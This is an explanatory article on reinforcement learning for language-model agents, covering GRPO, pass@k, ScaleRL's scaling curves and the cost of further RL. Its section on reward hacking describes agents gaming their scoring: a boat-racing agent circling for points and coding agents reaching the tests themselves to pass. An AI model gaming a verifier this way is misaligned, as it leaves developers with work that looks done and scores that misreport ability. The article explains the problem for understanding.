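# Reinforcement learning in language-model agents: what training runs and evaluations show about its gains and limits

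## How a language model is trained by reward

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Repeatedly picking a token and appending it to the text produces an answer, a proof or a program. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, its attempt receives a score from a program or another model, and the training algorithm makes attempts that scored well more likely. Since 2024, AI companies have used RL to train language models to reason, and then to act as agents that run commands, search the web and edit files over many steps to finish a job. It is less clear how much ability RL adds and at what cost. Scores can stop rising or become more expensive to raise, and sometimes they rise without any improvement in the underlying ability.

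### From imitation to reward

Training begins with pretraining. The developer feeds the model a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) classes this as behaviour cloning, since the model copies what people wrote. The resulting base model may write a correct solution to a maths problem or a fluent wrong one, and the training objective doesn't measure whether the solution is correct.

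One remedy is to collect worked solutions from people and train the model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. But good demonstrations are hard to get in quantity, and a model that only imitates them may never surpass them. RL needs no demonstrations, only a way to score the model's attempts. For some years, developers collected human judgements of which of two answers was better, trained a second network (a reward model) to predict those judgements, and used its output as the reward. A newer approach was to choose tasks that an ordinary program can mark, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a programming exercise with a set of tests. Researchers call the resulting score a verifiable reward and the program that assigns it a verifier.

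OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model of this generation. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard American maths competition for high-school students, with a single attempt at each. The older GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's accuracy rose with more RL and with more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. The post does not describe the RL algorithm.

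In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for training a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying RL to a base model without any supervised fine-tuning. Its researchers rewarded correct answers and the use of the right format, with equal weight. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the version published in Nature, reports that R1-Zero's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew steadily longer, and it began to stop and recheck its work. The team had supplied no demonstrations of this, although the base model's training text presumably included many examples of people correcting themselves.

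R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single chain, so DeepSeek added further rounds of fine-tuning and RL to make the better-known R1. Both models were also limited as agents. Guo and colleagues listed R1's inability to use search engines or calculators as a limitation, and predicted that RL would soon fix it.

RL on checkable tasks is now standard at the leading AI companies. An RL environment is a training task bundled with the simulated computer, tools and verifier it needs. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe these environments as central to how those companies train their models. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year.

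### One training step

R1-Zero was trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO is still the most common choice for training agents, according to *Agentic RL* by the machine-learning writer cameronrwolfe. The numbers below are for R1-Zero and come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

At each step, the training software takes 32 questions, and the model answers each one 16 times. The answers differ because the model picks its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. A complete attempt, including the reasoning, is called a rollout, so one step uses 512 rollouts.

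The verifier then scores the model's answers. For maths, DeepSeek's model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For code, a compiler ran the program against prepared test cases. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models in this part of the training because its researchers had observed that language models learn to exploit them in large runs.

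A raw score is hard to use on its own. Passing a question that the model nearly always gets right is no news, while passing one that it nearly always misses is worth reinforcing. So the algorithm compares each rollout with the others of the same question and computes its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight rollouts of one task and two of them pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the group mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73. Each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The total comes to zero, as it always does: two passes at +1.73 balance six failures at −0.58. Other results in a group of eight give these values:

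| Passes out of 8 | Group mean | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

The update pushes the model strongly towards a lone success and equally strongly away from a lone failure. But when all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every difference is zero and the group provides no training signal about the task. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

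This is common when a task is very hard or very easy for the model. If the model passes a task 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no pass, and the computing power spent on them is largely wasted. The same holds for a task it passes 99% of the time, where most groups contain no failure. At a pass rate of 50%, fewer than one group in a hundred is useless. A run therefore needs tasks of moderate difficulty for the current model, and tasks that used to be useful become too easy as the model improves. *Reasoning Curriculum*, a 2025 study of RL on maths, addressed this by keeping only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

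The last part of the step changes the weights. For every token in a rollout, the software works out which small change to the weights would make that token more likely at that position, scales the change by the rollout's advantage, and adds up the results over the batch. This makes tokens from rollouts that scored above their group's average more likely, and tokens from those that scored below it less likely.

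GRPO also restrains changes to the model in two ways. The first, clipping, compares the probability of an output under the current weights with its probability under the weights that produced it. Once that ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction, the algorithm stops adjusting the weights to move it further. Clipping matters because DeepSeek split each block of 8,192 rollouts into 16 batches, so by the last batch the model had already drifted from the version that produced them. The second is a penalty for straying too far from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. *Reasoning Curriculum* dropped the penalty to encourage exploration, and developers of commercial agents, including Cursor, have made their own changes.

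Then the cycle starts again with the updated model. R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps, which works out at about 5.3 million rollouts.

GRPO was introduced as a less resource-intensive replacement for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO gets its baseline from a second network, called a value model or critic, which estimates at each token how much reward to expect. That network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory. It is also hard to train when the only reward comes at the very end. DeepSeek's researchers removed it and used the group mean as the baseline instead. In their first test, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The rewards in that test still came from a learned reward model. However, a group mean provides no estimate partway through a rollout, so every token in a rollout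 gets the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the result.

### What changes for agents

A maths model writes one long answer and the verifier marks it, whereas an agent works in a loop. An agent asked to fix a bug might write a few lines of reasoning and then a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a project. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the command and adds the result to the text the model sees. The model reads the result, opens a file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error and tries again. This whole sequence is one rollout.

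The update rule can stay much the same, but producing the rollouts takes serious engineering. Agents alter the machine they work on, so every rollout needs a fresh copy to keep one agent's mistake from spoiling another's attempt. One team quoted by cameronrwolfe started 512 containers (small simulated computers) in parallel at each iteration and crashed the software that managed them. The training code also has to mask out tool results, such as an error message from a test run, because the model did not write them and the update should not make them more or less likely.

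The agent also works with partial information. In the single-answer setting, everything relevant is in the prompt and the text so far, whereas an agent has only the information its tool calls return. The cause of a bug may be in a file it never opens, and the same web search may return different results tomorrow. Zhang and colleagues use this difference to separate the two kinds of training formally. They treat the older, single-answer kind as one decision made with full information, and agent training as a long series of decisions in a world the model can only partly observe.

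The reward often still comes only once, at the end of a rollout. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of this problem by the independent researcher Zhang (2026), puts single-answer rollouts at roughly 500 to 30,000 tokens. Agent rollouts run for 10 to 100 turns or more and commonly use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one coding set-up, rollouts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and each received a single pass-or-fail reward.

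This makes it hard to tell which step mattered, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose an agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3 and follows it with sixty sensible actions that cannot rescue the job. GRPO penalizes the sixty sensible actions as much as the mistake. It also reinforces a blunder if the agent recovers and passes. Some of this averages out over many rollouts, because a habit that usually hurts will appear more often in failures than in passes, but long agent rollouts are slow and expensive to produce.

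Zhang's survey counts 56 core methods proposed as fixes, published between January 2024 and July 2026. One family rewards intermediate steps. The DeepSeekMath researchers had already tried this for maths, using a model that marked each step of the reasoning. Using such a model brings back a learned judge, with the weaknesses that DeepSeek later wanted to avoid. Another approach uses the progress summaries that agents on long tasks periodically write to save space. The method in *Self-Credit* (2026) has the model use these summaries to cite the turns that mattered. It then compares the cited actions across successful and failed rollouts of the same task and strengthens the advantage of the cited turns.

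Other researchers want to bring back the value model. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that groups also create a scheduling problem, because rollouts of the same agent task finish at very different times and GRPO cannot use any of them until the slowest is done. If training continues in the meantime, the rollouts that finished early are out of date by the time they are used. Their method runs one rollout per task, trains on it as soon as it ends, and uses a value model for the baseline. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, it raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, while GRPO with the same stabilising changes reached 27.0%.

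That is a gap of about 14 tasks out of 500 on one model, which is weak evidence by itself, but there is some other support. The Chinese developer Z.ai used the method to train GLM-5.2, a large open model. *Li²SAO* (2026) tested a lighter version without the pretrained value model and found that GRPO did better on single-answer reasoning, while the single-rollout method did better on agent tasks, as one would expect if GRPO's main problem is long, uneven rollouts.

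### Counting successes

How good a model looks depends on how many tries it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds; pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt success. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex. For each problem, the tester draws n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that are correct. Then

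pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Averaging the result over all the problems gives the benchmark score.

If a model makes ten attempts at one problem and two are correct, the formula gives pass@1 = 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

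Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@5 by treating a measured success rate as exact gives a biased estimate, which is too low on average. If the measured rate is 20%, this method puts the chance of five failures in a row at 0.8⁵, which makes pass@5 about 0.67. The bias arises because the 20% is measured from a few attempts, and the errors in it do not cancel out when the failure rate is raised to the fifth power.

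A model can solve many more problems when it gets more attempts. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. A user would get the second result only with a way to identify a correct program among the hundred. A further-tuned version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the problems' own tests to choose a sample, and 44.5% when they chose the sample to which the model had given the highest average log-probability.

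Pass@k also matters for training, because the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one pass is the model's pass@8 on that task. Where pass@8 is close to zero, GRPO with groups of eight has almost nothing to reinforce. RL can also raise pass@1 a great deal by turning rare successes into regular ones, without making the model able to solve any new problem. Researchers disagree about how often RL's gains are only of this kind.

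### Reward hacking

RL improves whatever the verifier measures, which only approximates what the developer wants. Reward hacking is earning reward, or a passing score, without doing the task as intended.

The classic example is older than language-model agents. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for getting round the course. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect the racing well enough. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way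 round the track, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the result to shaping rewards, which are bonuses along the way that make a task easier to learn. Adding the bonus for targets changed the best strategy, so that going in circles earned more reward than finishing the race. The agent had learned what it was rewarded for, and a better learning algorithm would probably have found the lagoon sooner.

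Rewards for language models have the same weakness. A learned reward model can give high scores to answers that people would not prefer, and the more a language model trains against it, the more such answers the language model finds. In the last RL stage of R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. Rule-based verifiers are harder to exploit. If a maths problem has one numerical answer, about the worst a model can do is reach it by bad reasoning or a lucky guess. Software tests can be exploited in more ways, because they check only the behaviour their author thought to check, and an agent with a command line may be able to access the tests themselves. If it passes that way, the rollout earns the same positive advantage as an honest solution, and the update makes every step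 of it more likely.

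## How the ScaleRL study predicts where a training run levels off

Even with a verifier that no model can cheat, the score in an RL run eventually levels off, and developers would like to predict that level before paying for the whole run. Such forecasts are routine in pretraining. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve (a scaling law) to the results, and use it to estimate how well a much larger run will do. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for an equivalent for RL, which had none. They did most of the work at Meta and presented it at the ICLR 2026 conference. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). By their figures, DeepSeek's whole RL run for R1-Zero used 100,000, on older chips.

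The study produced a curve for forecasting runs and a training recipe called ScaleRL, assembled almost entirely from other teams' methods.

### The curve

Most of the experiments trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with checkable answers. The researchers first fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, then ran RL on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 problems, going through the set repeatedly. They kept 1,000 randomly chosen problems out of training. Every 100 steps the model attempted each of these 16 times, and the share of correct attempts gave its pass rate. To the pass rates they fitted this curve:

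R(C) − R0 = (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point. R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches, so A − R0 is the limit on how much the pass rate can rise. Cmid is the compute at which the pass rate has risen by half that amount, because the right-hand side equals (A − R0)/2 when C equals Cmid, whatever B is. B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that midpoint.

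Take some invented figures: R0 = 0.30, A = 0.60 and Cmid = 2,000 GPU-hours. The pass rates for two values of B are:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 8,000 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 32,000 | 0.58 | 0.599 |
| 128,000 | 0.595 | 0.600 |

With B = 1, the run gains 15 points in the first 2,000 hours and little more than one in the last 96,000. Well past the midpoint, the remaining distance to the ceiling is roughly (A − R0) × (Cmid/C)^B, so each doubling of compute divides it by about 2^B. In the study's larger runs, the fitted B for maths was between 1.65 and 2.44, so doubling compute late in a run removed about two-thirds to four-fifths of the remaining distance.

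In the formula, A is the level a recipe will eventually reach, while B and Cmid determine how soon it gets there. A score from a single point in training reflects both, so a fast recipe with a low ceiling will beat a slow one with a high ceiling in a short comparison but lose to it in a long one. Khatri and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose recipes for a high A first and for speed second.

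### Checking the forecast

The researchers compared individual design choices in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, tested the combined recipe in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, and then trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. For that last run, they fitted the curve to the scores up to 50,000 GPU-hours and let training continue. The later scores closely followed the curve, which had a fitted ceiling of 0.645. The researchers did the same with Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model, fitting the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and training to 45,000, and the later scores again followed the curve.

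This test is less demanding than the doubling of compute suggests. With the paper's fitted values for the long run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70, Cmid = 10,909), the model had made about 93% of its total improvement by 50,000 GPU-hours and was predicted to reach about 98% by 100,000. Since the starting score, R0, cannot be below zero, the forecast rise was at most about three percentage points. Three repeats of a smaller ScaleRL run gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 either way, so the researchers treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. The forecast would still help a developer decide whether a gain of at most three points justifies another 50,000 GPU-hours.

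The predicted ceiling also depends on the shape of the curve being fitted. Pretraining studies usually fit a power law, in which each doubling of compute, from the start, shrinks the distance to the ceiling by a fixed proportion. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the long run's scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the scores before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. Their S-shaped curve gave 0.645 in both cases, and 0.655 when fitted to the entire run. The best arguments for the S-shape are this stability and the fact that the run flattened where the curve predicted.

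The forecast assumes that training stays stable, because its curve can only rise and cannot represent a collapse. Several recipes in the study did collapse. The team's version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Instability usually came with truncation, where a rollout hits the length limit before the model has given an answer. With batches of 768 rollouts, once 10–15% were truncated, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. In ScaleRL runs on the same model, truncation stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

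### Which choices moved the ceiling

The single change with the largest effect was computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, both in the software that generates rollouts and in the software that updates the weights. This fix, from the Chinese company MiniMax, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. RL systems usually use separate software for the two steps, and the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small errors matter.

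Switching the loss function from DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to CISPO, another MiniMax method, also raised the ceiling by a large margin in the short runs. In GRPO and DAPO, clipping drops some tokens from the update. CISPO keeps those tokens in the update but limits their weight. Changing the clipping threshold changed the ceiling with DAPO, whereas CISPO gave much the same result across a range of thresholds.

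Other choices mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. PipelineRL, a method from researchers at ServiceNow, sends new weights to the machines generating rollouts as soon as the weights are ready, even mid-rollout, so less hardware sits idle. In the main comparison, it reached a similar ceiling to the usual alternating set-up with much less compute. Three ways of scaling the advantage, including GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, performed about equally well. Groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per problem also performed about equally well when the total batch stayed the same.

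The paper's abstract separates choices that shift the ceiling from those that affect only efficiency more sharply than the rest of the paper does. It lists the choice between PipelineRL and the alternative as affecting only efficiency, but an appendix calls it one of the few that shift the ceiling. Dropping problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling in the short runs, but the abstract also puts this kind of data selection under efficiency.

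In a second round of experiments, the team started from the full ScaleRL recipe, reversed one choice at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings came out within the 0.02 margin. Going back to DAPO slowed learning (B fell from 2.01 to 1.77) but barely lowered the ceiling. The 32-bit fix, which had added nine points earlier, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout. The nine-point gain was therefore specific to one fragile recipe. Several of these choices probably guard against the same instabilities, in which case a recipe can lose any one of them without much harm.

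Larger changes to the set-up moved the ceiling even with the full recipe in place. All the values below are for the same kind of maths problems:

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling A | B | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
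| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Longer rollouts raised the ceiling by 3.5 points but needed more than four times as much compute to reach the halfway mark, so they seemed the worse choice for a good part of training. Scout overtook the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of its RL compute. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and it had different pretraining, so size may not explain the whole ten-point difference.

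### One run's ceiling and the limits of RL

A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so the curve of any model that keeps improving must eventually flatten. These flattening curves therefore don't show that RL itself stops producing gains. The level at which a curve flattens is more informative. The 8-billion-parameter model flattened at about 0.645, while it was still failing about a third of its attempts. That figure depends on the problem set, and the same model would have had a higher ceiling on easier problems.

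The validation problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues chose them this way because it gives clean curves, and they found that scores on the 2024 AIME generally rose along with the validation score. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the validation score kept rising, so an accurate forecast of the validation score can mislead a developer who cares about other tasks.

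The formula also holds only for a fixed model, fixed training data and a fixed recipe. The table above shows that changing one of these gives the run a new ceiling. The model that levelled off at 0.61 had reached the limit of what that set-up could achieve on those problems, but the fit doesn't explain why. One possible explanation is falling entropy, meaning that a model's choices become less varied, but the runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 lost entropy at nearly the same rate per step and still levelled off at different scores.

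Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes log-linear growth in the model's success on its training tasks, which means that each doubling of RL steps added about the same number of points. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) also reports log-linear gains, over many thousands of steps. Both results are compatible with a ceiling, because the middle of an S-shaped curve is close to log-linear. In the invented example with B = 1, going from 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours adds five points, and so does going from 2,000 to 4,000. Those gains fit a straight line on a log scale, but the next two doublings add four points and then less than three.

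Microsoft's set-up also changed during its long run on science, maths and programming problems. The team raised the limit on rollout length in stages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, and moved the run onto newer base models by fine-tuning each one on successful rollouts from the run so far. Khatri and colleagues found that longer rollouts and a stronger model raised the ceiling, so a steady climb may be a series of S-curves, each beginning before the last has flattened.

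Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths and another on maths with some programming problems added. They fitted both an S-curve and a log-linear curve to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the maths-only run stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the mixed run flattened, following the S-curve. So a developer with only the early part of a run may be unable to tell whether a ceiling is near. The forecasts were also much more reliable on maths than on programming and planning tasks, where the scores were noisier.

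Khatri and colleagues mostly varied the recipe. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the model instead, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, again on maths. Larger models consistently learned more from the same compute and data, which fits the Scout result, but this advantage showed signs of saturating as the models grew. Such saturation concerns what a developer gains by moving to a bigger model, whereas A in the ScaleRL curve concerns what a single model gains from more training.

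Tan and colleagues describe the relationship between performance and training resources with a power law rather than an S-curve. The two descriptions are similar far above the ScaleRL curve's midpoint, where that curve is also close to a power law, as the rule about dividing the remaining distance by 2^B shows. Tan and colleagues also found that when problems are scarce, the total volume of training data matters more than the number of distinct problems. This suggests that repeated passes through a set like Polaris-53K are useful, at least for maths.

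### Multi-step agents

All these fits come from models that write a single answer. Khatri and colleagues left agents to future work, and no published study seems to have fitted their curve to the first part of a multi-step agent's RL run and checked it against the rest. The agent studies of 2026 measure related things.

The closest is by He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on software bugs, websites, phone-style apps and maths with a Python tool. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, which was enough, they report, for success rates to reach a plateau in every domain. So agent runs do level off, at least at this scale. The researchers then measured how performance after training depended on the number of distinct environments, the number of distinct tasks, and the number of rollouts per task.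 For each of these quantities D they fitted

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

where L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, L∞ is the part that no amount of D removes, K is a constant and α measures how much additional data helps. For the 8-billion-parameter model on maths with Python, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts. In other words, doubling the number of environments removes about 25% of the removable loss, doubling the tasks about 16%, and doubling the rollouts about 7%. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and domain that they tried.

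The variety of environments matters. On software bugs, the team kept the number of environments at 64 but drew them from eight code repositories instead of making 64 variants of one. Success on unfamiliar repositories rose from 18.0% to 26.1% with the same compute. This is good evidence that an agent's plateau, too, depends on what it trains on. The result is slightly at odds with Tan and colleagues' finding that repeating training problems is nearly as good as using new ones, although an agent has more to adapt to in an unfamiliar repository than a model does in another maths problem.

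He and colleagues did test a forecast. From runs with the two smaller models, they predicted that the 14-billion-parameter model would succeed 51.7% of the time at four times the largest compute used in the fit, and it succeeded 51.3% of the time. But they tested this on maths with a Python tool, the least agent-like of their domains. They also predicted the end point of a new run, whereas the ScaleRL curve predicts the later course of a run already under way.

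Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple fitted a scaling law to 849 trained agents in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026). They likewise found that, as budgets grow, a wider variety of tools and databases becomes more useful than extra tasks. They trained all 849 agents to imitate a stronger model, because an RL run for every setting would have been "prohibitively expensive". *EdgeBench* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to agents' performance across 134 tasks, but the horizontal axis is the time an agent has spent working on a task, and no training is involved. Microsoft AI's report includes a long RL run for a coding agent and presents the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified as another log-linear climb.

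The curve may fit agent training less well. The forecasts by Cheng and colleagues were less reliable on programming and planning than on maths. Some agent rollouts run to well over 100,000 tokens, whereas Khatri and colleagues mostly allowed 14,000. At that length, the same compute covers fewer training steps, which leaves fewer scores to fit a curve to. Long rollouts are also more likely to hit a length limit and be truncated, which was the warning sign of collapse in the maths runs.

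## What the step from o1 to o3 says about the cost of further training

Training can stop being worth continuing well before a run reaches its ceiling, if each further gain costs far more than the last. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL on language models was close to that point. AI companies mostly keep their training curves secret, so Ord used charts from OpenAI's announcements of o1 and its successor, o3.

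### Reading the slopes

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on the AIME, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell that both were logarithmic and that each covered a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute.

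That works out at 30 points for every tenfold increase in inference compute and 16.5 points for every tenfold increase in RL compute. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope. Going from 20% to 80% then takes 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much RL compute, because halving the slope on a logarithmic axis squares the required multiple. By the same rule, ten times as much RL compute raises the score about as much as using three times as many reasoning tokens, since √10 is about 3.2.

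OpenAI showed a longer curve at the o3 launch. As RL compute increased 10,000-fold, accuracy on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, so the slope had stayed about the same. The last tenfold increase was the step from o1 to o3. On OpenAI's charts, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same performance, as the rule predicts. In turn, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but Ord infers the increase from the pattern, so this comparison can't be used to test the rule.

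Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI suggest that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in training compute takes roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute. If the required increase in RL compute is the square of the required increase in inference compute, the same gain would take 1,000², or a million, times as much RL compute.

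This argument draws a long series of inferences from two marketing charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, objects that the axes have no numbers, the points are few, and outsiders don't know the details that scaling trends often depend on. The estimates are also sensitive to the slope. With the measured slope of 16.5 points instead of a rounded 15, the 10,000 becomes about 4,300 and the million becomes less than 300,000.

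A better training recipe would change the answer far more. If it doubled the slope, RL would scale as well as inference, and the millionfold increase would become a thousandfold one. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL's slope was more than twice GRPO's in the study by Khatri and colleagues, though at much smaller scales than o1's. The GRPO version in that study also became unstable, so the comparison may overstate ScaleRL's advantage. But OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it trained o1 and o3, and someone has probably improved on those early recipes since.

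### How much a model learns from one pass or fail

Ord thinks the poor scaling fits a basic handicap: per unit of training compute, RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining. When a model pretrains on 10,000 tokens of text, it makes 10,000 predictions and gets a correction for each. When it writes a rollout of 10,000 tokens, the verifier may return only a pass or a fail. That is at most one bit of information, and less if the result was predictable. At a pass rate of p, the average is

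−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which comes to 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. Agents do worse still, since a coding agent may write and read more than 100,000 tokens for its one result.

If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute at every level of performance, its line would sit further to the right but have the same slope. For the line to be flatter, that multiple has to grow during training, as it would if rollouts got longer. Suppose rollouts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps so far. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If performance rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in steps, it will rise half as steeply when plotted against compute, which is what Ord found. R1-Zero's answers did grow steadily longer as it trained, but whether o1's grew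 at anything like this rate is not public.

More fundamentally, the number of bits doesn't measure the value of what a model learns. Many of the corrections in pretraining concern which synonym, surname or piece of formatting came next. A pass on a hard problem may provide only a single bit, but it strengthens reasoning that worked, and the model may be able to use that reasoning elsewhere.

Some evidence for this comes from pretraining loss, the standard measure of how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all the tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. OpenAI calls it log-perplexity. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on the RL stage. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared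 the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

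GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to improve by pretraining a bigger model, and it scored ten points more than GPT-4o. o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o with no better loss, so a small amount of feedback produced a large gain. The table is weaker evidence against the argument about cost. o3 used ten times as much RL as o1 but scored only 6.5 points more, and both scores also reflect the long reasoning that these models do before they answer.

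### Why the early gains were cheap

If RL scales so badly, it may seem odd that companies got so much out of it. Ord's explanation is that they started from almost nothing. In one illustration, o1's RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining and o3's adds 10%. The table continues that series, with pretraining costing 1 unit throughout:

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training cost | Increase over the previous row |
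|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

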